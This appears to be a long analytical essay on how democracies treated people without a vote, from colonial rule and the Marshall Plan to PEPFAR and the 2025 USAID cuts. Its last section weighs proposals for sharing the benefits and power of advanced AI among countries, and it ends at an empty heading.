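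Some aid reached the colonies directly, as when Marshall grants paid for part of France's spending on its empire. The United States could also use up to 5 per cent of the counterpart funds for its own expenses in Europe and to obtain scarce raw materials. By August 1951 it had committed more than $160 million in this way, mostly in colonial territories. The projects included nickel mines in New Caledonia and bauxite mines in Jamaica. These mines probably brought jobs and roads, but the money was for materials the United States needed, and people in the colonies had no elected government of their own to bargain over the terms.

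Marshall aid could also work against an empire, as the Dutch case shows. Indonesian nationalists had declared independence in August 1945, and the Netherlands fought to restore its rule. In December 1948 Dutch troops captured the republic's capital and its president, Sukarno. The United States suspended the Marshall aid intended for Indonesia but kept sending aid to the Netherlands itself. Early in 1949 senators led by Owen Brewster, a Republican, proposed cutting off the Dutch altogether. The Senate chose a milder clause that would stop aid only to countries facing United Nations enforcement action. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, warned the Dutch foreign minister that Congress might also refuse the Netherlands military aid. The Dutch agreed to negotiate and handed over sovereignty on 27 December 1949.

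It is hard to say how much the American threats mattered, since Indonesian guerrillas controlled much of the countryside and the Dutch could not have held the islands for long. Sympathy for colonial subjects was also not the only American motive, and policy towards the people of Indonesia and Indochina depended heavily on which side the communists were on. The Indonesian republic had crushed a communist uprising in September 1948, so American officials had begun to see it as a barrier to communism. In Indochina the nationalists were communists, so the United States gave France money to fight them, and by 1954 it was paying most of the cost of that war.

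### PEPFAR

After the Korean War began in 1950, Washington shifted its aid to Europe towards rearmament. Congress later funded smaller programmes in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in 1961 the United States set up the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to run them. According to the Swaminomics column *Marshall Plan*, total American aid averaged 1.5 per cent of national income in the Marshall years. By 2023 it had fallen to 0.24 per cent, which put the United States 25th among 30 donor countries.

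The most successful of the later programmes is probably the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, when few Africans with HIV could get the drugs that keep patients alive. Mandavilli recounts in *New PEPFAR data show worrying declines in testing and treatment for HIV* that it first aimed to treat two million people over five years. The United States has since spent more than $100 billion on it. Most accounts credit PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives. That number comes from models, but the drugs' effect on each patient is large and well established, so the programme certainly saved a great many people.

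PEPFAR is the strongest evidence in the record that Americans will help outsiders out of decency. African patients had little to offer American politicians. Evangelical Christians, doctors and AIDS activists pressed for the programme, and both parties supported it for two decades. The American public's preferences still shaped what patients got. The original law reserved a third of prevention money for programmes that promoted abstinence until marriage, although African health officials often wanted to spend it differently.

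### The end of USAID

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump suspended most foreign aid. Officials at first told organisations abroad to stop handing out HIV drugs already in their clinics, and later allowed treatment to resume. On 10 March the administration announced that it was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. It formally closed the agency on 1 July, saying that USAID had misspent billions and had little to show for its work since the end of the Cold War, according to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025). All foreign aid had made up less than 1 per cent of the federal budget, according to The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed*.

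Other democracies were also cutting aid. The same month, Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025) listed reductions of 40 per cent by Britain, 37 per cent by France and 30 per cent by the Netherlands. Their article in the medical journal *The Lancet*, *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, also gave the best-known estimate of the deaths that would follow the closure of USAID.

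They collected figures on deaths and USAID funding in 133 poorer countries from 2001 to 2021, and grouped the countries into four bands by annual USAID spending per person, from under $2 to more than $7. They then compared a country's death rate in years of higher and lower funding, adjusting for income, sanitation, health spending and other influences. Death rates were 15 per cent lower with the highest funding than with the lowest. They found no such link for deaths from injuries, which aid should not affect much. Setting the funding to zero in their model added about 92 million deaths over the 21 years.

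The forecast compared funding held at its 2023 level with funding cut by 83 per cent in 2025 and stopped completely from 2026. It projected 14 million more deaths by 2030 under the cuts, with a range from 8.5 million to 19.7 million, including about 4.5 million deaths of children under five. The calculation assumes that removing aid does as much harm as providing it did good, and makes no specific allowance for other governments replacing the lost funding.

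Critics mostly attacked the estimate of lives saved. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) calculated that if death rates had stayed at their 2001 level for each age, 160 million more people would have died. The Lancet figure would mean that USAID prevented 58 per cent of those deaths, which the article calls absurd. The claim is harder to believe because China and India, which had more than 40 per cent of the population studied, received very little USAID money per head. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the Lancet researchers, because death rates in southern Africa would have risen after 2001 without HIV drugs. Aid could therefore have saved more lives than the fall in death rates alone suggests.

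Another critic, in a LessWrong post called *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, ran a simpler analysis that did not adjust for factors such as income and sanitation. The link between aid and lower mortality appeared in some versions and disappeared in others, depending for example on whether he sorted countries into bands separately for each year. He suspected the researchers of choosing methods that gave strong results, and complained that they had not published their code. A commenter replied that a cruder test will give weaker results, especially if it counts deaths from all causes, because most people, even in poor countries, die of things USAID did not try to prevent, such as heart disease. Many of these countries also register few deaths, so their mortality figures are partly estimates. The evidence that aid saved millions of lives is good, but the total is very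 uncertain.

### What the 2026 figures show

The Lancet forecast also assumed deeper cuts than the United States made in the first year. In April 2026 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, reported that USAID's spending fell by 23 per cent in the year to September 2025, and new commitments by 43 per cent. The first three months of that year came before the cuts. Congress had pressed the administration to restore some health programmes, and cancelled contracts still cost money to wind up.

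In December, the Center for Global Development (2025) estimated that lower spending in 2025 had led to 500,000 to a million deaths. It divided the cuts by the average cost of saving a life, which it put at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. By April, its researchers thought the toll for that year was probably much lower, except possibly in places in humanitarian crisis. In Yemen, for instance, new commitments fell from $753 million to $45 million.

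HIV treatment accounts for much of the change. As many as 3.7 million patients may have lost their drugs in early 2025, but by September about as many people were receiving them as a year before. Jeremy Lewin, who oversees foreign assistance at the State Department, called the figures "very, very good" (KIOS, *Two startlingly different views on long-awaited data on America's anti-HIV efforts*, 2026). The number of pregnant and breastfeeding women starting drugs to prevent infection had also more than doubled.

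Activists pointed to other figures in the same data. Between July and September 2025 PEPFAR tested 17.2 million people, down from 21.9 million a year earlier, and diagnosed 307,000 instead of 385,000. About 1.8 per cent of the people tested had HIV in both years, so the fall in diagnoses probably means that clinics missed infected people, not that fewer people were infected. The people they missed will fall ill later and may infect others in the meantime.

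In a survey by the AIDS research foundation amfAR, organisations that had received PEPFAR money reported closing more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and losing more than 16,000 full-time staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (2026). Fewer than a quarter of the organisations surveyed responded, so nobody knows how typical they were. But PEPFAR's own accounts show that spending on prevention fell by 51 per cent in a year.

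### Help that voters can end

Marshall aid lasted as long as it did partly because it had an end date, so members of Congress could tell voters that the bill would shrink every year and then stop. When the aid ended, the recipients had power stations, trained managers and exports to sell. Their combined deficit in gold and dollars, more than $8 billion in 1947, had disappeared by the first half of 1953. HIV patients who depend on American aid, by contrast, need drugs every day for life, and the virus returns within weeks if the drugs run out. Even after twenty years of generous aid, they are still at risk because American politics can change in a single election.

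PEPFAR was easy to cut because few Americans chose their president in 2024 based on HIV clinics in Uganda, and hardly any politician would lose a seat over the cuts. But it kept most of its patients on treatment. Some members of Congress still cared about the programme, and health workers in several countries carried on without pay. South Africa's government, which already paid for most of its own HIV treatment, took over some of the services that PEPFAR dropped. Nigeria provided an extra $200 million for health in 2025, but American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million.

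The United States now wants recipient governments to take over more of the cost and has been signing new health agreements with them. *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, from i-Base, reports that these agreements commit recipients to supplying health records and other data to the United States and giving American companies preferential contracts. These governments can bargain, as the Europeans did in 1948, but most are much poorer, and their patients cannot wait long for a better offer.

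## What explains the differences between the cases

Six cases can suggest why democracies treated some outsiders much better than others, but they are too few to prove it. The table compares the cases on eight possible causes. Its entries are rough judgements, and some conditions changed partway through a period of rule.

| Possible cause | British India | Algeria and French West Africa | Philippines and Puerto Rico | Western Germany | Japan and Okinawa | Marshall Plan and later aid |
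|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby rival | Russia, then Japan from 1942 | Other empires until about 1900 | Japan, in the Pacific | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, then China too | Soviet Union for Marshall aid, none for HIV aid |
| Ruler's need for labour or resources | Taxes, soldiers, a market for cloth | Land, labour, soldiers | Bases, sugar | Coal | Little on the mainland, land for bases in Okinawa | Some raw materials |
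| Settlers with votes | Very few | Many in Algeria, few in West Africa | Few | None | None | None |
| Cost to home taxpayers | Almost none before 1940 | Small before 1946 | Mainly the army and navy | Large | Large for food, less for troops | All of the aid |
| Announced end date | None until February 1947 | None for most of the period | 1934 for the Philippines, none for Puerto Rico | None | Conditions for the mainland, none for Okinawa | 1952 for Marshall aid |
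| Publicity at home | Low until late 1943 | Low until the Algerian war | High in 1899–1902, then low | High | Low | High in 1947–48 |
| Racial hierarchy | Strong | Strong, and part of the law | Strong, and part of court rulings | Weak | Strong, especially in wartime | Weak in Europe |
| Existing skills and institutions | Old trades, few modern schools | Few modern schools | Some towns and schools | Industrial economy, past elections | The same on the mainland, less in Okinawa | Industrial economies in most of Europe |

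There are more possible causes than cases, so a reader can make almost any explanation fit. Western Germany had nearly every advantage in the table and India had very few, so comparing the two can't separate one cause from another. Comparisons within a case are more useful, because the ruler or the population stays the same while something else changes.

### Contrasts inside the cases

The skills and institutions people already had help explain how fast they recovered, but not how their rulers treated them. Germans in the Soviet zone had much the same schools and factories as Germans in the west, but the Soviet Union took far more from its zone than the western Allies took from theirs. French officials made the people they governed pay for nearly everything in both the Rhineland and Dakar.

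The presence of a nearby rival explains American aid better than it explains American reforms. Fear of communism persuaded Congress to pay for Marshall aid. But Japanese women gained the vote and tenant farmers gained their land before Washington's main aim in Japan was to hold back the Soviet Union, and the Cold War brought the mass dismissal of suspected communists there. A rival could also make things worse for the people in between. Officials in Bengal took away fishermen's boats because Japan threatened to invade, and American generals were unwilling to give up Okinawa because it was near China and the Soviet Union. The Americans had to keep West Germans and mainland Japanese fairly content because they needed them to work and to choose the American side, whereas in Okinawa they mainly needed the land.

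Needing people's labour did not guarantee good treatment either. Ruhr miners and Calcutta's war workers got enough food while people around them went hungry. The French needed West African labour just as badly, but took it by force. A skilled miner was hard to replace and dug little coal when he was hungry, whereas French officials could replace an exhausted road worker with a man from the next village.

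The presence of settlers who could vote explains who lost land and political rights in Algeria, but not forced labour, which was widespread in West African colonies with hardly any settlers.

Cost to home taxpayers had the most reliable effect, because it got legislators' attention. They then looked for the cheapest way to stop paying. In Germany, that meant letting the factories run. In West Africa after 1946, it meant giving African ministers control of their budgets and, with it, responsibility for the workers' claims. For the HIV clinics, it meant ending the funding. Japan fits this pattern less neatly. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004), a study of military occupations, cites a calculation by Finn that Japan paid twice as much for the occupation as it received in American aid.

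A set departure date helped Filipinos, and Puerto Ricans have never had one, but western Germany and mainland Japan did well without one. Edelstein doubts that deadlines are worth much, because a ruler in firm control can miss one with few consequences, and if people do believe the deadline, armed groups have a reason to wait until the troops leave. By one count he cites, the British government declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it intended to leave Egypt, but it did not fully leave until the 1950s. He prefers handing over power in stages in return for cooperation, which is roughly what happened in Germany and Japan. The United States may have kept to the Philippine date because its farm lobbies and opponents of immigration wanted it to.

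Publicity tended to come late. The US Senate heard evidence of torture in the Philippines when the war was nearly over. Photographs of the Bengal famine appeared from August 1943, but the British war cabinet again refused to divert ships that September. French readers knew about torture in Algiers in 1957, but the war lasted another five years. The American public paid little attention to the occupation of Japan, but land reform went ahead there.

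Japan is also the best evidence that racial prejudice did not determine how a democracy treated people. The US government had interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the war, and in a December 1944 poll about one American in eight wanted to kill all the Japanese. Within two years, American taxpayers were buying food for Japan. Governments could also treat people who had no vote badly without hating them. Race had more influence over who became an outsider, as French citizenship law in Algeria and the Insular Cases in the United States show.

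### Leaders and the people who keep them in office

Several of these contrasts depend on whether leaders had to please anyone who would lose something if outsiders suffered. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow tried to work this out formally in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which sets out their selectorate theory.

The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is all the voters and the coalition is roughly half of them. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be a million party members and the coalition a thousand generals and officials.

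Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend on staying in office. Split among a coalition of a thousand people, that is $100,000 each. A coalition of 10 million would get $10 each, and would probably rather have the whole sum spent on clean water or defence. So leaders with large coalitions tend to provide things that benefit everyone, while leaders with small ones tend to hand out private rewards. The size of the coalition relative to the group it is drawn from also matters. If a challenger picks a new coalition more or less at random, a supporter who changes sides in the one-party state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in it, so supporters there stay loyal even if the leader keeps much of the money.

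Outsiders are in neither group, so on this theory a leader spends nothing on them unless it benefits someone in the coalition. The Four Communes and the laws of 1946 fit well, since treatment improved for people who gained representation in Paris. The war cabinet's refusals over Bengal fit too. PEPFAR fits only if the coalition includes people who care about strangers, as evangelical Christians and AIDS activists did. The theory can allow for such people, but it doesn't predict how much they will care.

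Under this theory, we should also expect democracies that win wars to prefer compliant governments to democratic ones in the countries they defeat. Loot shared among millions of voters would give each of them very little, so the leader gains more from a concession that benefits all of them, such as a base, an alliance or a secure oil supply. The defeated country's government has to provide it, even if its own people object. An elected government that did so could lose the next election, but a dictator needs to satisfy only a few people, and foreign aid can pay them.

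In *Intervention and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) tested this on countries where foreign armies had intervened. They compared each country's later political record with an estimate of how it would have developed without the intervention, and found little improvement in democracy and often some decline.

The American-backed coups in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 fit the prediction. So do Okinawa, where the Americans removed the elected mayor of Naha, and Algeria, where French officials rigged an election in 1948 to get a docile assembly. In southern Korea, by Edelstein's account, the American occupiers backed almost any anti-communist, whether or not ordinary Koreans wanted him.

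West Germany and mainland Japan are the obvious exceptions. A defender of the theory can answer that most voters there also feared the Soviet Union, so the United States could expect elections to produce governments it liked. In Italy in 1948, where that was less certain, the CIA secretly financed the communists' opponents. The Americans also blocked public ownership in Hesse after a majority had voted for it. This suggests that a democratic victor will allow democracy abroad when it finds the likely results acceptable, a weaker claim than the original but one that fits the record better.

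Installing compliant rulers may also work out badly for the country that does it. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposing a new regime damaged relations between the two countries more often than it improved them. This does not refute the prediction, because leaders can want compliant rulers even if installing them seldom works.

The statistical support for selectorate theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from democracy in general. When they added a measure of democracy to the tests, most of the important results disappeared. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied that year with new tests that they thought upheld the theory. The dispute matters less for outsiders than it might seem, because both coalition size and wider democratic institutions mainly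 protect people inside the country.

### Beyond the famous successes

The occupations of Germany and Japan are famous because they went well, and anyone who studies only them will overestimate what occupiers can do. Edelstein tried to correct for this by assessing 24 occupations since 1815. He left out colonies because their rulers meant to stay, though he included the Philippines as a borderline case. He rated seven occupations as successes, four as mixed and thirteen as failures. Six of the seven successes began between 1943 and 1945. The seventh, the allied occupation of France after Napoleon, was the only success among the sixteen occupations that began at other times.

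He thought three conditions mattered most. One was a population that accepted the need for help, usually after a destructive war. Another was an outside threat that both sides feared. The last was a believable promise to leave.

| Condition | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outside threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared outside threat, and no serious threat from within | 1 | 2 | 8 |
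| Threat from groups inside the territory | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Highly believable promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly believable promise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise not believable | 0 | 2 | 10 |

These are small numbers, and Edelstein assigned the labels himself, knowing how each occupation had ended. He also judged success by whether an occupation served the occupier's interests at a reasonable cost. By that standard, Okinawa counts as a success because the Americans kept it for 27 years, and so does the Soviet occupation of northern Korea because the north stayed in the communist bloc. The Philippines counts as a failure. Those judgements make little sense from the point of view of the people living under occupation, so his list is better evidence about why rulers get what they want than about how they treat the people they govern.

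A rival explanation is that results depended mainly on how much effort the occupiers made. In *America's Role in Nation-Building*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues (2003) compared Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. They acknowledged that Germany and Japan were already industrial and fairly homogeneous, but pointed out that democracy had made some progress in Bosnia and Kosovo, where ethnic hatreds were worse than in Somalia or Haiti. They thought the main difference was the time, troops and money that the occupiers committed. The United States and its allies had put 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops per person into Kosovo as into Afghanistan. American forces also suffered the most combat deaths in the operations with the fewest troops.

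Their own figures for Japan weaken this explanation. Japan received less aid per person than Haiti and about as much as Afghanistan, and had far fewer troops per person than Kosovo. *America's Role in Nation-Building* attributes the success in Japan to the cooperation of the existing government and the exhaustion of the people. The Americans found these conditions there and could not have created them with aid. Edelstein also complained that such studies don't examine why an occupier makes a large effort in one place and a small one in another. Rich countries had strong reasons to stop a war in the Balkans that was sending refugees into western Europe. Afghanistan later received much more effort, but the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, after the United States had stayed for nearly twenty years and spent more than $140 billion on reconstruction.

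*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) covers a larger sample of seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state removed another's leader by force or threat. It matches these countries with similar ones where this had not happened, because interveners may choose places where democracy was unlikely anyway. On average, the countries with imposed leaders gained little democracy compared with the matched countries. Sponsoring elections did not help much unless the country was fairly rich, fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. International Security's summary of the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies. American interventions did no better than those of other democracies.

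Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, praised the study but thought its definition left out cases where intervention may have helped. It excluded the 1995 Dayton settlement in Bosnia and American pressure on El Salvador's government in the 1980s, because neither deposed a leader. It also excluded failures, such as the American-backed rebels in Angola who lost their war. Peceny guessed that adding both kinds of case would leave the results roughly unchanged. He also noted that active efforts to build institutions were associated with more democracy in the simple comparison, and that the link became weak only among the matched countries. The study is also evidence against one claim by Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, since it found that democracies often did try to build democratic institutions after removing a leader.

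The other studies are no more encouraging. *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?* (Jones, Wilson and colleagues, 2005) looked at nine efforts to establish order and found that all but two had failed or had mixed results. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) used two centuries of cases and found that imposing a new regime makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely.

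### Iraq, 2003 to 2004

The occupation of Iraq failed on most measures, even though it had several of the advantages in the table at the start of this section. No American settlers wanted Iraqi land. American taxpayers bore large costs, and the war was in the news every day. In November 2003 the occupiers agreed to hand over power by 30 June 2004, and they met that deadline.

Before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. The deputy defence secretary called this "wildly off the mark". Later in 2003 Iraq had about 130,000 American troops and 21,000 others, or about six per thousand people, while Kosovo had started with about twenty per thousand. According to Wilson Quarterly's *A Formula for Iraq*, Iraq would have needed 53,000 international police to match Kosovo's number per person. The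 administration did ask for $21 billion, about enough to match Kosovo's aid per person.

Congress approved $18.4 billion for Iraq's reconstruction, but by the handover officials had spent only about 2 per cent of it. They relied instead on Iraqi oil revenue, and American auditors later found that they had failed to keep proper track of $8.8 billion passed to Iraqi ministries. In its first year, the occupation's funding looked more like that of British rule in India, which Indians paid for, than that of the Marshall Plan, which Americans paid for.

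In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator of Iraq, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army, which left several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. The Americans had also dismissed huge numbers of former Nazis in Germany, but the German army had lost decisively and most Germans did not expect it to return. In Iraq the dismissals contributed to an insurgency among Sunni Arabs, who had held most of the power under Saddam.

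The occupiers also avoided elections they might lose. In June Bremer cancelled one in Najaf, and officers stopped local elections elsewhere. Under the November agreement, caucuses in each province would choose a national assembly. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most respected Shia cleric in Iraq, demanded a direct vote, and tens of thousands marched in support in January 2004. The Americans dropped the caucuses, and Iraqis elected an assembly in January 2005. Selectorate theory accounts well for the caucuses. Sistani got elections because the Americans could not risk a Shia uprising as well as a Sunni one, which gave him a kind of influence Bengal's farm labourers never had.

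By 2012 the Iraq War had killed about 4,500 American troops and, by conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and had cost more than $4.5 trillion. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* described Iraq at the time as barely more democratic than before the invasion. That may be too harsh, because Iraqis have continued to hold competitive elections since then. But tens of thousands of people died in the years of civil war that followed the occupation.

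### Did autocracies treat outsiders worse?

The Congo comes close to an experiment, because the same territory passed from one man's rule to a parliament's. From 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State, and the Belgian parliament had no say in governing it. His officials claimed the wild rubber as state property and made villages deliver fixed amounts of it. Soldiers took women hostage until the men brought enough, burned villages that resisted, and cut off hands to prove they had not wasted bullets. Nobody knows how many people died, because the first census came decades later. Estimates of the fall in population range from around a million to ten million, with much of the fall due to disease and a low birth rate.

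Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arriving from the Congo were full of rubber and left carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He began a campaign, and in 1904 the British government published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, on the abuses. A commission appointed by Leopold himself confirmed most of Casement's findings. In 1908 the Belgian parliament took over the Congo, and within a few years the system of hostage-taking and forced rubber collection had largely ended.

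This is good evidence that a parliament was better than Leopold, though plantation rubber from Asia was also making wild rubber less profitable. But from 1917 officials made villagers grow cotton and other crops for up to 60 days a year, and they put heavy pressure on people to work in the mines. Parliament required the colony to cover its own costs and charged it 50 million francs as a token of gratitude to Leopold. Belgian rule eventually brought many primary schools and clinics, but no Congolese voted in an election until 1957, and fewer than thirty had a university degree at independence in 1960.

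France, a democracy, did much the same as Leopold across the river. In 1899 it divided most of the French Congo among about forty companies, which also took hostages to force people to collect rubber. After a scandal, the explorer Pierre de Brazza led an official inquiry in 1905, but the government kept the report secret. Belgium took over Leopold's Congo in 1908 under pressure from Britain and the United States, but no foreign government pressed France as hard. Foreign pressure may have done as much as Belgian voters to end Leopold's rubber system.

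Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and Korea from 1910 to 1945. It was never a full democracy in those years, although all adult men could vote from 1925. By most estimates, income per person in both colonies grew by close to 2 per cent a year before the Pacific War, much faster than in British India. Japan built railways and irrigation, reorganised land records and raised harvests. By the early 1940s about 70 per cent of school-age children in Taiwan were in primary school, compared with fewer than half in Korea. In India, fewer than one in five people could read at the first census after independence.

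The growth mostly served Japan. Korea exported so much rice that Koreans ate over a third less of it in the 1930s than in the 1910s, and many ate imported millet instead. In 1919 the authorities put down peaceful protests for independence, killing about 550 people by official figures and 7,500 by a nationalist count. During the war Japan sent some 700,000 Koreans to work in its mines and factories, many by force, and coerced tens of thousands of women, a large share of them Korean, into military brothels. It also pressed Koreans to take Japanese names. Koreans in Korea could not vote for Japan's parliament, but those who moved to Japan could, much as Puerto Ricans can vote for Congress if they move to Florida. In 1932 Tokyo voters elected a Korean to parliament.

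Historians and economists still disagree about the effects of Japanese colonial rule. Atul Kohli traced South Korea's later growth partly to the capable, intrusive state the Japanese built. Stephan Haggard, David Kang and Chung-in Moon replied that war and the division of the country destroyed much of that inheritance, and that later South Korean governments deserve more of the credit. Either way, Korea and Taiwan show that a harsh ruler can invest heavily in a colony it expects to keep, while a democracy could be more restrained and still invest very little, as Britain did in India in the 1930s.

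Other comparisons favour the democracies somewhat. France abolished forced labour in its African colonies in 1946, while Portugal, a dictatorship, kept it until the early 1960s. No democracy in the twentieth century did anything comparable to the German occupation of Poland, which killed nearly six million people. The nineteenth-century record is less favourable to democracies. In the 1850s California's elected legislature paid militias that hunted down and killed Native people, whom most of its voters wanted off the land. In Edelstein's list of occupations, democratic and autocratic occupiers succeeded at similar rates. On a rough sorting, powers that were at least partly democratic succeeded in five of nineteen occupations, and autocracies acting alone succeeded in one of four.

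### Colonial rule and later prosperity

In *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009), the economists James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote compared 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Islands that had spent a century longer under colonial rule had modern incomes about 40 per cent higher, and lower infant mortality.

Colonisers might have chosen the best islands and kept them longest, so Feyrer and Sacerdote used differences in prevailing winds. Sailing ships reached some islands more easily than others, so the winds influenced when Europeans arrived for reasons that had little to do with the islands' wealth. The method works only if the wind has no other effect on modern incomes, which is open to doubt because the same winds carried trade and migrants. Modern incomes also leave out the people who died. On many Caribbean islands, disease and forced labour wiped out most of the original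 population and planters then brought in enslaved Africans, so living standards there today are those of a different people. Some small islands, including Bermuda, are also still dependencies because they are rich and find the arrangement profitable.

Ola Olsson (2009), in *On the Democratic Legacy of Colonialism*, found that countries with longer colonial rule tend to be more democratic today. Most of the link came from former British colonies and territories colonised after about 1850. Alexander Lee and Jack Paine (2019), in *British Colonialism and Democracy*, found that former British colonies were more democratic than others just after independence. The gap then largely disappeared as some former British colonies lost their democracies and other countries became democratic, many of them after the Cold War. This suggests that elections held before the colonial power left, as in India,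 gave a new state an early democratic advantage that could fade.

All these comparisons are difficult because empires did not choose or leave their colonies at random, and very few poor countries escaped colonial rule, so there is little to compare the colonies with. Iyer's study of India, in which an apparent advantage of direct British rule disappeared, shows how large the error can be. Wealth and democracy in 2000 are also poor measures of how a government treated the people living under it in 1900, many of whom died without seeing any benefit.

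## Whether the evidence carries over to advanced AI

Every ruler in these cases either needed something from outsiders, such as soldiers, labour or support against a rival, or had reason to fear them. A government with a large enough lead in AI might need and fear them much less. Some people expect a government to gain such a lead within years, and a few have proposed what other countries should receive.

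### What the proposals offer

Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, that democracies form a coalition to build AI together. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Coalition members would share advanced chips and the equipment to make them, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while denying chips to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei wants to steadily increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out.

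Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to pass on. Many of them have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, so they are among the countries most exposed to an engineered disease or a cyberattack. Ryan argues that people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, and that inspectors need access to wherever the dangers are, including unfriendly countries. He wants the United Nations to start work on inspecting advanced AI, with the most exposed states playing a central role in setting the standards.

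Ryan's precedent is the nuclear safeguards system, which included rivals as well as friends. The precedent is mixed because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them. Amodei can also reply that his coalition is open to newcomers. But French citizenship was formally open to West Africans too, and hardly any qualified. How open the coalition was in practice would depend largely on who judged the applicants.

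Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a more specific proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is a working note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites. The United States would own 52 per cent of it, and Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would own 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy a further 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

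The remaining 10 per cent is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large AI models without permission. These countries could also buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a broader one may not be feasible.

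The voting rules give outsiders little protection. Influence over decisions is listed as a benefit for members, so the reserved 10 per cent probably carries no votes. If only voting shares count, the United States would have between 58 and 78 per cent of the vote, depending on how much of the 23 per cent other countries bought. If they bought less than 11 percentage points of that 23 per cent, the United States alone would have the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions, including whether a country is in good standing. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty attached to it omits that condition.

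Writers on AI policy distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power. Money, medicines and monitored use of a model can improve people's lives without changing who makes decisions. A veto over how the model is used, or a copy of the model itself, gives the recipient power. The line is blurry, because a large income that nobody can take back also gives the recipient some power. Some advocates of sharing benefits cite the Marshall Plan, which helped the United States as well as Europe. But Europeans kept the power stations and machinery when the aid ended, whereas a company can cut off access to an AI model in minutes.

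Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that benefit-sharing has done much to correct imbalances of power. Poorer countries have usually failed to get a fair return for the genetic material they supply to medical researchers in rich ones, and few have gained much from space technology despite the United Nations' hope that exploration would benefit everyone. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that poorer countries look for something to bargain with, such as India's huge market, which technology companies want.

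### What a share would be worth

Suppose the Forethought project paid out $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of what the world now produces. The reserve for countries in good standing would be worth $100 billion, half divided equally among countries and half divided by population. If 190 countries with a total of 8 billion people qualified, each country would get about $263 million plus $6.25 for each inhabitant.

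| Country | Population, roughly | Yearly payment | Per person | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | $9.3 billion | $6 | 0.2% |
| Nigeria | 230 million | $1.7 billion | $7 | 0.7% |
| Malawi | 21 million | $390 million | $19 | 3% |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $263 million | $26,000 | Over 400% |

Marshall aid was worth perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the recipients' income on average. Malawi would receive about the same share, because its people are poor and the basic payment, which is equal for every country, is large for a country of its size. Nigeria and India would receive a much smaller share. For India to receive 2.5 per cent of its income, the project would have to pay out more than $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of current world output. The equal payment would also make Tuvalu rich, which is an odd result.

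On the same assumptions, the United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, as a return on its investment. Countries in good standing would receive their shares without investing anything, and Congress would not have to renew the payments every year, as it did under the Marshall Plan. But the project could reinvest its profits instead of paying them out, and members could vote that a country was no longer in good standing.

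AGI might make the payout far larger than $1 trillion. But the income of rich countries would probably rise too, so a payment that looks generous today could be small next to what the owners received.

### Labour, cost, resistance and rivalry

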